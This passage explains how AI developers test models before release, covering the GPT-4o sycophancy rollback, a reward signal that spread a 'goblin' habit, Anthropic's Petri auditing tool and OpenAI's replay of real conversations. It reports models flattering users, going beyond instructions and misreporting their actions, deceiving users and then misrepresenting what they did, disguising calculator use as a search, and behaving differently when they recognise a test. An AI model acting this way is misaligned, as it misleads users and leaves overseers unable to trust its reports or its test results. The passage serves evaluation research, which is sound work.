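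The trial lacked a test oracle that would count a flattering answer as a failure. It had enough conversations to produce such answers, since if half of all answers are flattering, ten conversations with one answer each will include at least one flattering answer 99.9% of the time. User approval was part of the reward, so training had already pushed the model towards answers users approve of. Measuring approval again could show that this had worked, but not that it was a bad idea, just as CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end could not show that the agent was ignoring the coin.

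A user who is told that a risky plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up immediately and find out only months later that the plan was bad. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A better test needs to measure an outcome that flattery doesn't improve. For example, a tester could submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks. If the marks differ, at least one is wrong, as with a chess program's evaluations of mirrored positions.

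### From release to withdrawal

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

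Users' complaints helped expose the fault, which user ratings had hidden. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model fawned over users even where the context didn't call for agreement. A complaint can describe a pattern like this across many answers, while a thumbs-up records only that someone liked one answer.

Unlike the players who tried to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, ChatGPT users had not chosen to look for weaknesses. Many were asking for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said had not been a primary focus.

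OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to give expert testers more influence, invite some users to try new models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

By September 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended, that could block a model even from internal use. That month it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in alignment tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), in the tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and give an inaccurate account of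 what it had done. A poor test result was enough to stop this release, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had released a model despite its testers' doubts. But the two models had different faults, so the decision doesn't show that the new tests would catch another fault that users like.

### Goblins and a single reward signal

OpenAI never isolated a single cause of the GPT-4o fault in its published accounts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more trivial problem, for which the company came closer to isolating one. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The model was putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and later models did it even more.

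At the time, ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

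OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without those instructions. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's own responses as examples for later training, which spread the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. A developer who tested only the setting with the faulty reward would have missed the habit spreading to other settings. Removing the reward also does not repair models that have already learned from it.

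### Automated agents as test users

Companies now use language models to look for such faults before release. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that holds long conversations with the model under test. It works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario or a behaviour to investigate.
2. A language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates any tools that the tested model tries to use. It chooses each message in light of the previous answers.
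3. Another language model, the judge, scores the conversation for sycophancy, deception and other behaviours.
4. Researchers read the conversations that look most worrying.

This can reveal problems that develop over several messages and that a fixed set of single questions would miss, such as a model gradually starting to encourage a user's delusion.

The first version came with 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic ran each of the 181 instructions with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges from different companies scored every conversation. Each tested model therefore had 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

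Petri searches for failures, so its scores are not failure rates. They depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke a given behaviour, and Anthropic says they are mainly useful for comparing models. Someone also has to think of the right scenarios, much as someone has to list the right coincidences for the CoinRun tests.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

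### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message and has the new model write the next response. Other language models then check the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known ones. This is random testing on the distribution of real use, so it can estimate failure rates.

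In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and made similar predictions for earlier models in hindsight. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might be 15.

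They also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Both methods applied in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were about as good on average as those from the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

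The method's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system. When they applied the method to GPT-5.1 in hindsight, though, it revealed calculator hacking, then a new behavior that OpenAI had not been tracking.

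Replaying conversations would have tested the new GPT-4o on users' requests for personal advice. But its flattery would have counted as a failure only if OpenAI had written a test for it or an automated auditor had recognised it as a problem. The method also generates only one new response per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a flattering model would influence each other over the following hour. In early experiments, however, simulating more messages did not noticeably improve the estimates.

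A random sample of one million conversations would still probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. To catch such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as Uesato and colleagues did for the humanoid.

Outside researchers usually can't get recent conversations because they are private, as OpenAI notes. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough for a rough estimate.

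### Mistaken judges and recognised tests

Both methods use language models as test oracles, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose 10 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, and a judge catches them all but also flags one honest response in 1,000. It will flag about 110 responses, so the estimated rate of deception will be about 11 times the true rate.

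Checking the forecast after release may not reveal the judges' errors, because OpenAI uses the same judges before and after, so both rates can be wrong by the same factor and still agree. Judges may also share biases with the models they assess, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reports as a limitation of Petri. Using judges from several companies helps, but in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the two best-scoring models. To detect some kinds of deception, the judge also has to read the tested model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

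If a model recognises a test, it may behave differently, and good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A model is less likely to recognise a test that replays real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

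Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they suspected a test. But some models then overlooked the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so a lower misbehaviour score did not always mean better behaviour. Anthropic also had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated suspicions.
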